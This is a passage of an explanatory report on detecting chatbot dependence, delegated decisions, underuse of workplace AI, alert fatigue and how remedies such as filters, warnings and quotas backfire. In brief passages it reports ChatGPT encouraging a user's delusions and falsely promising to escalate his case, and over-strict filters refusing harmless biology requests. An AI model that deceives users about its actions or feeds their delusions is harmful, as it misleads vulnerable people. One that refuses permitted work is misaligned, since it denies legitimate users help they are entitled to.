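At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and Nguyen and colleagues found visible harm connected with the AI in 10.5%. The 63.2% does not contradict OpenAI's 0.15%, because the histories came from users of companion apps and the list of behaviours is broad. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which is not very alarming on its own.

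The more worrying behaviours were much rarer. Users said only five times that they had no need to talk to others, and the raters found one case of a user compulsively returning to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues tested language models as detectors, and the models did well enough on 12 of the 14 behaviours but missed every instance of these two.

The tests also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because one message in five was a real case. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs occurred 16 times in 12,726 user messages. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 82% in the tests and about 2% across all the messages.

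Fiction also makes dependence harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 histories by hand because they consisted only of role play. Software monitoring a live service would have to recognise by itself that a user who tells a vampire character "I can't live without you" is writing a story.

### Handing over personal decisions

Some people let a chatbot decide what they believe or how they treat others. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and for instructions such as how many hours to wait before sending them. They appeared to send each message almost unchanged, then came back for the next one.

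A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as coding help. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user was handing over moral judgments to the chatbot, and whether the user was handing over actions that depend on personal values. Staff saw only summaries of grouped conversations, produced with Clio.

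Anthropic reports severe ratings in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Severe emotional attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200. These ratings describe a potential for harm, since the researchers could not see what users truly valued or did next. About 0.048% of conversations contained some evidence that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

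That interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it doesn't account for the classifier's errors. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. About 1 conversation in 245 received a moderate rating for distorted beliefs. If the model rated one in ten truly moderate cases as severe, those errors could make up roughly half of its severe ratings.

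The rates also can't be converted to numbers of people, because one troubled user may have dozens of conversations. Handing over a decision isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues note that patients reasonably defer to doctors, and that some adults choose relationships in which someone else has authority.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which conversations are harmful. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice and regretted it, but those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. A provider that relied on complaints would therefore be unlikely to hear from some of the users it had most seriously misled.

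### Loneliness and hours of use

Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a link between chatbot use and loneliness doesn't show that one causes the other. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, and almost half of those in severe distress do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. This is plausible, but people who are already withdrawing from others might also keep using a companion for longer.

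*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice settings, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

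On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

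Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, dealt with selection better by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

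This is decent evidence that AI use makes some people a little lonelier. However, participants knew how long they had to abstain, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropouts. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked family or colleagues for help. The experiment therefore measured the loss of ordinary contact with other people more than emotional attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised study of a companion chatbot that found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

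Hours of use are easy for providers to count but may be a poor warning sign of emotional dependence. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness about equally for heavy and light daily users. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) similarly reports that young adults' own accounts of dependence don't match measures based on time. A programmer may use a chatbot all day without any attachment to it, while the woman who asks about her friends may be dependent on it even if she uses it for only ten minutes a day.

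The content of conversations can help identify people who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small group triggered some of them in over half of their conversations. In a smaller sample of about 400 people, those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers were measuring something real.

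A provider can't look for emotional dependence only in companion apps or in conversations that begin with talk about feelings. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how emotional support often grows out of ordinary tasks on general chatbots. A user might start by asking for help with a birthday message, for example.

### Carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next

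Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of a dependent user's conversations and 1% of everyone else's, and the software can look back over 30 conversations.

| Rule for flagging a user | Dependent users flagged | Other users flagged | Precision if 0.15% are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
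| One sign in 30 conversations | 96% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Three signs in 30 conversations | 59% | 0.3% | 21% |

Flagging users only after repeated signs makes each flag far more informative, but four in five flags would still be wrong, and the stricter rule misses more dependent users. In practice, signs also cluster, so a bereaved user may show three in one bad week and then recover.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way for ChatGPT to take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. A model writes short factual notes about those conversations, called "safety summaries", which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT can use when a serious concern arises later. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

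OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

The notes don't cover emotional reliance. Adding it would be a big step, because dependence can build up over months without any emergency. OpenAI would have to keep the notes for longer, and the notes would describe things like a user's friendships and marriage.

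### Whether providers should look at all

The argument from duty of care is strongest when the provider has evidence that nobody else has. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

Providers also have some ability to detect such harm. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of chats in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a man named Allan Brooks to believe, among other things, that the fate of the world was in his hands. When applied to the chats, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation within OpenAI. A company can't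 easily argue that such harm is a private matter if its product helps to cause it and its tools can detect it.

The opposing argument is that people tell chatbots things because nobody else is listening. A former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center that she had felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Adults are also entitled to prefer a chatbot's company, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without harming anyone. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) use this conflict in a training exercise where a panicking user has asked a chatbot for privacy. Trainees must decide whether the chatbot should alert someone else and whether it should tell the user.

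Much of this disagreement is about what happens after detection. Phang and colleagues measured emotional use without anyone reading the conversations, which exposes users far less than human review does. As with threats of violence, weaker evidence can justify a milder response, such as a gentler reply. Telling someone else about an adult's attachment to a chatbot is hard to justify when attachment is the only concern.

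OpenAI relies mostly on milder responses. It trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems too attached, and ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use or direct someone in distress to a helpline. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by around 80%, but it did not report whether users became less dependent. Nguyen and colleagues recommend basing the strength of a response on whether signs recur and combine, so that one bad evening would not trigger a strong response.

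OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen, but only about a risk of self-harm. An adult user names another adult, who has to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no part of the chat.

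The user's consent addresses much of the privacy objection. But the scheme works only for people who sign up in advance and have someone to name, and the most isolated users may have nobody.

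## Detecting underuse

Underuse is harder to see in usage logs than dependence on a chatbot, which leaves a long record of conversations. If an insurance employee never opens the claims assistant and pays a duplicate bill it could have caught, the logs contain no conversation and the payment looks like any other. An operator therefore has to estimate how often people could usefully have used a system and compare that with how often they did.

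### Choosing what to divide by

Suppose the insurer has licences for 100 staff, and 90 of them open the assistant in a given month, so adoption is 90%. That month, staff handle 1,000 claims of a kind where a trial showed that the assistant helps, and they use it on 300. The adoption rate doesn't measure underuse, which is 70% because staff handled 700 of those claims without the assistant.

Commercial dashboards mostly count users. According to Young, Microsoft's dashboard counts people as active if they have used its Copilot assistant at least once in the past 28 days. He also cites data from ActivTrak, a workforce analytics company, in which 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work.

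A denominator can also be too broad. If the insurer divided the 300 assisted claims by all 5,000 it handled that month, use would look very low, at 6%, although nobody has shown that the assistant would help with the other 4,000.

Even the 70% figure gives every missed occasion equal weight. If the assistant saved 20 minutes on each of the 300 claims and would have saved three minutes on each of the other 700, staff saved 100 hours and missed out on 35. That loss is about a quarter of the possible time savings, a much less alarming figure than 70%.

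The share of people who have tried an AI tool can be much higher than the share of occasions on which they use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial that randomly chose grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise maths on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Of the 563 students with detailed records in the second year, 96% messaged the tutor at least once. But the median student messaged it on only 33% of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

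### Four forms of underuse

People can underuse a system by never trying it, giving it up, ignoring its output or using it only for trivial tasks. An operator needs a different record to detect each of these.

| Form | What the insurer might see | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | A clerk has a licence but no activity | List of everyone with access, matched to usage records |
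| Tried and dropped | A clerk uses the assistant for two weeks, then stops | Dated usage records for each person |
| Opened but ignored | The assistant warns of a duplicate bill and the clerk pays it | The advice, saved alongside the final decision |
| Used only for trivial tasks | A clerk has it polish greetings but never check bills | The type of each task, compared with the clerk's whole workload |

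Detecting underuse requires a list of everyone with access, because someone who never uses a system doesn't appear in its logs. Researchers who study programmers often lack such a list and look for traces of AI in public code instead, so they can't distinguish a programmer who doesn't use AI from one whose use left no trace. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, avoided this problem by combining usage logs with personnel data on all the engineers who could have used the tools. It also separated first use from continued use.

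Monthly user counts can hide people who stop using a system. If 50 clerks use the assistant in January and 50 in February, they may be the same 50, or everyone from January may have stopped using it and 50 others started.

Ignored advice is harder to find because the operator has to link what the system recommended to what the person later did, and many systems don't record that link. If the insurer's assistant shows its warning in one program and the clerk approves the payment in another, the operator can't tell from either program's log alone that she ignored the warning.

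### Adoption telemetry

Young's method, adoption telemetry, is meant to find where a group of workers has stalled in adopting an AI system. It uses the list of people with access and records of when they used the system, how long each session lasted and whether the task succeeded. A program assigns each person to one of five stages, but the method reports results only for groups.

| Stage | Proposed signal |
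|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but no qualifying activity |
| Attempt | Has used the system at least once |
| Navigate | Active in at least three different weeks |
| Transform | Active in at least six weeks, with at least 60% of sessions running to 12 or more turns and at least 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Meets the conditions for Transform and has been active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

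The program uses further signals to identify the kind of problem. For example, it flags a group if a few enthusiasts account for most of the group's activity, or if the group's use falls below 40% of an earlier, established level. Young pairs each problem with a type of remedy. People who have never used the system may need to be told about it, while those who use it often but keep failing need coaching.

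To test the method, Young simulated six groups of 167 workers over 149 days. One was healthy and each of the others had a different problem, such as shallow use or repeated failure. The program diagnosed all six as intended. At least 98% of both the healthy and shallow-use groups became regular users, so the two would have looked alike in a count of active users. But a quarter of the healthy group reached the last two stages, compared with none of the shallow-use group.

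The test also showed that a single adoption score can hide differences between groups. The shallow group and the failing group both scored 49.9 out of 100, although the shallow group succeeded at 69.6% of its tasks and the failing group at 34.5%. A manager who saw only the score might send both groups on the same training course.

All of these results come from simulated data. Young acknowledges that he developed the simulated problems and the thresholds together, so the test shows that the program can find the patterns he designed it to find. It doesn't show that three weeks of activity is the right threshold for regular use, or that real teams with these patterns have the problems he describes. A better test would be to diagnose real teams, randomly give some of them the recommended remedy, and check whether they improved more than the rest.

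The session-length threshold seems particularly doubtful. A clerk who gets each repair bill checked in a single exchange would never get past Navigate, however much the assistant helped her. Someone who has to keep rephrasing a simple request could easily reach 12 turns.

Young also points out that the same record can be a good sign in one system and a bad sign in another. If the insurer uses an AI agent to prepare payments for a clerk's approval, a payment that goes out without review suggests that someone has bypassed a safeguard. If it uses an agent to sort incoming post by itself, the agent is meant to finish without review, and a clerk who checks every envelope may be underusing it. Falling use is also ambiguous, because people may start fewer tasks by hand after abandoning an agent or after automating the work. Young proposes recording whether people accepted, overrode or never reviewed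 an agent's work, but he has not built or tested this part.

### False alarms

Hospitals have long experience of people ignoring automated advice. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, but doctors can override the warning and prescribe both. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated that doctors overrode 90% of these warnings. Young gives the range across studies as 49% to 96%. A 2025 review by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average at 79.8%, with studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates vary too much between hospitals for either average to be a useful target.

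A high override rate may not be a problem. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 100 matter, and each has an override rate of 90%. The first follows the 100 warnings that matter and overrides the rest. The second overrides warnings without reading them, and so endangers patients by dismissing about 90 of the 100 that matter.

Many warnings seem to be irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers checked 382 warnings against patients' records and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all warnings was probably higher. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at another hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed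 as very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

Some overrides of software warnings are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode warnings most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of them appropriate and the other 158 inappropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The providers' software already screened out many unimportant warnings, so filtering had not been enough to prevent dangerous overrides.

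*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can also make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the warnings that matter. An override rate doesn't show whether doctors are acting from habit or good judgment. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For example, if the insurer's clerks acted on 80% of correct warnings about duplicate bills in the first month and 50% six months later, that would be good evidence of fatigue, provided the cases had not become harder.

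Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across different kinds of warning. If doctors override all kinds at a similarly high rate, they have probably stopped reading them. If they override one kind far more than the rest, they may be misjudging that risk, and cutting the total number of warnings may do little good.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

People may also abandon a system because they have seen it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to predict from admissions data how well business students had done. Some participants first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

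Participants who had seen the model's predictions, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them an average of $1.78 and their own predictions earned $1.38. The result held across several experiments, including one where the model's errors were about half as large as people's. Participants consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but they usually did not lose confidence in a person after seeing that person make larger errors.

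In this work, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose themselves, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. The work therefore doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, though it is often cited as proof that they do. In one of Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. They moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Experienced professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

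Whether people use an AI system also depends on the kind of mistakes they see it make. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports four experiments, one of them with a language model. Mistakes that even a novice could spot put people off more than equally large mistakes that were harder to notice. Participants similarly avoided another person who made a blatant mistake, so some of what looks like prejudice against machines may be ordinary caution about anyone who seems incompetent. A clerk might stop trusting an assistant that reads £1,200 as £12,000, even if it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

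Aversion to AI may also weaken as its use becomes normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had people read about a college admissions system that missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. When participants were told that people usually did the job, they rated the error 0.78 points more serious on a six-point scale if an algorithm made it than if a person did. When they were told that algorithms usually did the job, the gap was only 0.31 points. But these were judgments about a fictional college, and people may react differently when a mistake affects their own work.

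Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the setting and was changing rapidly, so an operator shouldn't assume that its own staff are averse. The insurer could check by comparing clerks who had just received an obviously wrong figure from the assistant with clerks who handled similar claims but hadn't received one. If the first group used the assistant less than the second over the next month, the mistake probably put them off.

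People may reject good advice for reasons other than distrust. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that workers may override an algorithm they know is better than they are, because someone who never overrides it may struggle to justify keeping their job. Skill at the task may not prevent underuse. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, the West Point cadets identified aircraft far better than the public but failed to follow correct advice about as often (44.4% against 45.1%).

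### When access is not enough

The Tennessee students had no obvious practical reason to avoid Khanmigo. It was free and one click away, and they had time set aside for maths. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, which suggests the students had not simply overlooked it.

The messages students did send often had little content. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts. The bare answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so a student who replies "48" may be using it as intended.

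Whether this was harmful underuse is less clear. Students assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year, roughly what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor. In a smaller experiment in the same district, AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question, but the benefit a week later was small and uncertain. Some students who ignored the tutor after a mistake may have worked out the answer themselves. To measure what the rest lost, researchers would have to randomly vary how much students used the tutor.

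An experiment in India came closer, though it concerned Khan Academy's practice software. Schools received help protecting practice time, supervising students and monitoring progress. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that weekly use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. This is good evidence that the earlier low use had limited students' learning, although the supervision may have helped in other ways too.

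### When non-use is reasonable

An employee who doesn't use a tool may have judged it correctly. Suppose the claims assistant saves a clerk ten minutes when its draft is good and adds 15 minutes to her work when she has to find and fix a mistake. If 90% of its drafts about repair bills are good, it saves her an average of 7.5 minutes per draft. If only half its drafts about injuries are good, it adds an average of 2.5 minutes per draft. A clerk who uses it for repairs and ignores it for injuries is doing the right thing, even if she looks like a reluctant adopter in the usage records.

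The insurer can test this by randomly assigning claims to be handled with or without the assistant, then comparing time and errors for each type of claim. The trial should include clerks who normally avoid the assistant, once they have had time to learn it. A trial of volunteers could overstate the benefit because the people who gain most from a tool are more likely to volunteer.

A relatively inexpensive way to detect underuse is to review a sample of finished work. For example, an experienced claims handler could run an insurer's AI assistant on 200 randomly chosen claims that clerks completed without it and check every disagreement. If the assistant finds six duplicate payments but also raises 30 false alarms, the insurer can weigh the money saved against the time wasted. With its help, the clerks would have caught at most those six duplicates, and possibly fewer, since they might have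 ignored some of the correct warnings.

Other people refuse on principle. A clerk may object to sending customers' medical details to an outside company, or to helping train a system that could replace her colleagues. In usage records, she looks the same as someone who has never heard of the assistant. Young suggests first checking that people know about the system and can open it. If they still don't use it, they are probably refusing, and the insurer has to ask them why, since a trial showing that the assistant saves time wouldn't answer an objection about privacy. Interviews work best when someone other than the clerk's manager conducts them and asks about particular recent claims, because a general answer like "I don't find it useful" could mean many things.

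Apparent non-users may also be using AI through a personal account, perhaps because they prefer a different chatbot or fear a reprimand. If 40 of the insurer's 100 clerks never open its assistant but 25 of those 40 use a private one, only 15 are going without AI. The insurer's more urgent problem is then that the 25 may be sending customers' details outside the company, which training them to use AI would not fix.

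Network records can show when a work computer connected to a chatbot's website and roughly how much data it sent. They usually don't show what the clerk typed, which could be details of a claim or a personal question. They also miss anything she does on her own phone over a mobile network. A recorded connection is therefore a reason to ask about hidden use, but a lack of connections is only weak evidence that there is none.

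An anonymous survey may get more honest answers, especially if a person's replies can't give them away. In one design, each clerk privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she has used a personal AI account for work. If 65 of 100 clerks say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 15 came from the roughly 50 who answered truthfully, so about 30% of clerks have used a personal account. No single "yes" shows for certain that a clerk has used one. The coin toss also makes the estimate less precise, and with only 100 clerks the margin of error is about 19 percentage points.

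## How a remedy for one failure can cause another

An operator has to work out which failure its records indicate before it can choose a remedy. Many records fit misuse, over-reliance and underuse equally well, and most also have an innocent explanation. The table gives four examples from the insurer.

| Record | If misuse | If over-reliance | If underuse | If healthy use | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
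| A clerk's requests jump tenfold in a week | A thief has her password | She asks the assistant to make decisions she used to make herself | She pads her count to meet a quota and does the real work by hand | A storm has brought in hundreds of claims | Compare her requests with the claims assigned to her, and ask her |
| A clerk accepts 99% of drafts | He is approving payments to an accomplice | He doesn't read them | He asks only for greetings, which are never wrong | The drafts are nearly always right | Audit a random sample of the drafts he accepted |
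| A team's use falls by half in a month | Staff have moved customers' files to a banned chatbot | Staff let an agent run unattended, so they send fewer requests | Staff gave up after an obvious mistake | Fewer claims came in | Look for changes in workload, software or spending limits, then ask the team |
| The filter refuses many of a clerk's requests | She is trying to write scam letters | She keeps asking it to settle medical questions for her | She is about to give up on a tool she needs | She investigates fraud and has to quote scam letters | Read the refused requests with her job in mind |

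TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft staff were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month on AI, while the median was $300. The bill alone doesn't show whether an employee was running a valuable project or had left an agent repeating the same steps without progress. A fall in use can also mislead. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T had started limiting some employees' access to a programming assistant as companies' AI bills rose. Someone who saw only the usage logs might mistake this limit for a loss of trust in AI and send the programmers for training.

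Even when the operator diagnoses the failure correctly, the remedy can cause a different one.

### Filters that drive away honest users

A provider that tightens its filters against misuse will usually refuse more honest requests. In SecureBio's tests, OpenAI's Astra refused almost 5% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% for the previous model. If refusals were random, a biologist who sent 20 harmless requests would have about a 62% chance of at least one refusal, compared with 18% before. Some people who are refused that often will stop asking, so the tighter filters will have caused underuse.

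Refusal rates don't show how many customers leave, and they can fall because customers leave. Suppose 1,000 biologists and 99,000 other customers each send ten requests a day. The filter refuses 5% of the biologists' requests and 0.01% of everyone else's, or about 0.06% of the total. If half the biologists quit, the overall rate falls to about 0.035%. The provider might think the filter has improved, when the rate fell only because some of the customers it refused most often had left.

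Counting cancelled accounts also misses some departures. The developer of the life-science platform that Anthropic investigated kept using Claude and sent a competitor's model only the requests that Claude would refuse. Honest scientists on such a platform may hardly notice the switch, but Anthropic can no longer see the requests it was most worried about.

A provider could estimate how many users a filter's refusals drive away by comparing users whose harmless requests scored just above the filter's threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. The two groups asked for nearly the same things, but the filter refused only the first group. If 80% of the users just below the threshold were still active a month later, compared with 70% of those just above it, the refusals probably drove away about 10 of every 100 users just above the threshold.

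### Warnings that people apply to good advice too

A warning can make people more sceptical of an AI without making them better at recognising its mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this on 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and could change their answer. The researchers had arranged for much of the advice to be wrong.

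One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

On the logic questions, the highlighting and the implied answers both made people better at resisting wrong advice. Both groups also tended to follow right advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Only the simple reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. On the bean jars, no method improved that balance, and highlighting made people less likely to adopt helpful advice in full. No method significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

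The reminder's success on the logic questions is encouraging, but each participant answered only two. Bo and colleagues doubt the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

The experiment may also make warnings look better than they would be at work, because wrong advice was so common. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a warning lowers the over-reliance rate by *x* and raises the under-reliance rate by *y*. In yes-or-no decisions, the warning improves accuracy only if

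(1 − a)x > ay

A warning improves accuracy when the AI is right half the time if the extra share of wrong recommendations people reject (*x*) is larger than the extra share of right ones they reject (*y*), but when the AI is right 95% of the time, *x* has to be more than 19 times *y*. If a warning got the insurer's clerks to reject an extra 20% of the wrong recommendations, rejecting slightly more than an extra 1% of the right ones would make their decisions less accurate overall. The warning could still be worthwhile if mistaken payments cost far more than needless queries. If they cost ten times as much, *x* would have to be only about twice *y*.

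A stronger remedy is cognitive forcing, in which the software makes people think about the AI's output before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

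In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had written for five office tasks. The AI's work on three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people with no forced check. The checks didn't seem to make people reject sound work. If anything, people with no check rejected it most often.

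Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is uncertain. The group that did this gave the most accurate feedback in the unadjusted comparison, but the paper reports that, after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, this group had lower odds of being accurate than the group with no check. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although these had the worst results. An operator that chose a forced check by asking staff which one they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

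Forced checks can also fail in serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forced check failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

The insurer could test whether a check works for its own staff by trying it on planted claims, as long as some of those claims come with correct recommendations. It should also count the time the check takes. A 30-second check on 10,000 claims a month takes about 83 hours, and if managers don't allow for those hours, clerks will have to make up the time by reading less carefully.

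### Quotas that reward empty use

An employer worried about underuse may order its staff to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that did this in 2025. Only 14.8% of its office, sales and technical staff tried its new AI assistant in the first month, so the company required all of them, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned people the first time they missed the target and fined repeat offenders about 2% of average monthly pay.

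The order got people to try the assistant, and around 40% of staff used it for the first time in the next two months. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity was low in the first half of each month and surged before the deadline. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work. The real share of wasted queries may be higher, because this classification would have missed someone who asked 50 different but pointless questions about the company's products.

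After three months, headquarters cut the target to 100 in an informal memo. Some branches treated the memo as binding and others ignored it, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall, and any change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that the higher target had mostly added queries that weren't useful.

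The study also found that monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7% under the lower target, which is harder to explain. For a salesperson who works 160 hours a month, 7% is about 11 hours. Dropping 29 queries would save that much time only if each took 23 minutes, and typing a pointless question takes far less. The saving may have mattered more because it came at the end of the month, when salespeople might be trying to close deals. Or the branches that acted on the memo may have improved in other ways at the same time. Sales in the two groups of branches had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

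Staff may waste AI even without a fine. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and its internal KiroRank leaderboard scored employees on their AI activity. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that employees were said to be running AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb the ranking, and that Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026. According to the Miami Herald, an Amazon spokesperson said that a group of employees had built it as an informal tracker and that nobody had meant it to promote use for its own sake. If so, Amazon suffered much of the harm of a quota on tokens, the units by which AI companies charge, without setting one. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes an internal competition at Meta that also rewarded staff for using tokens.

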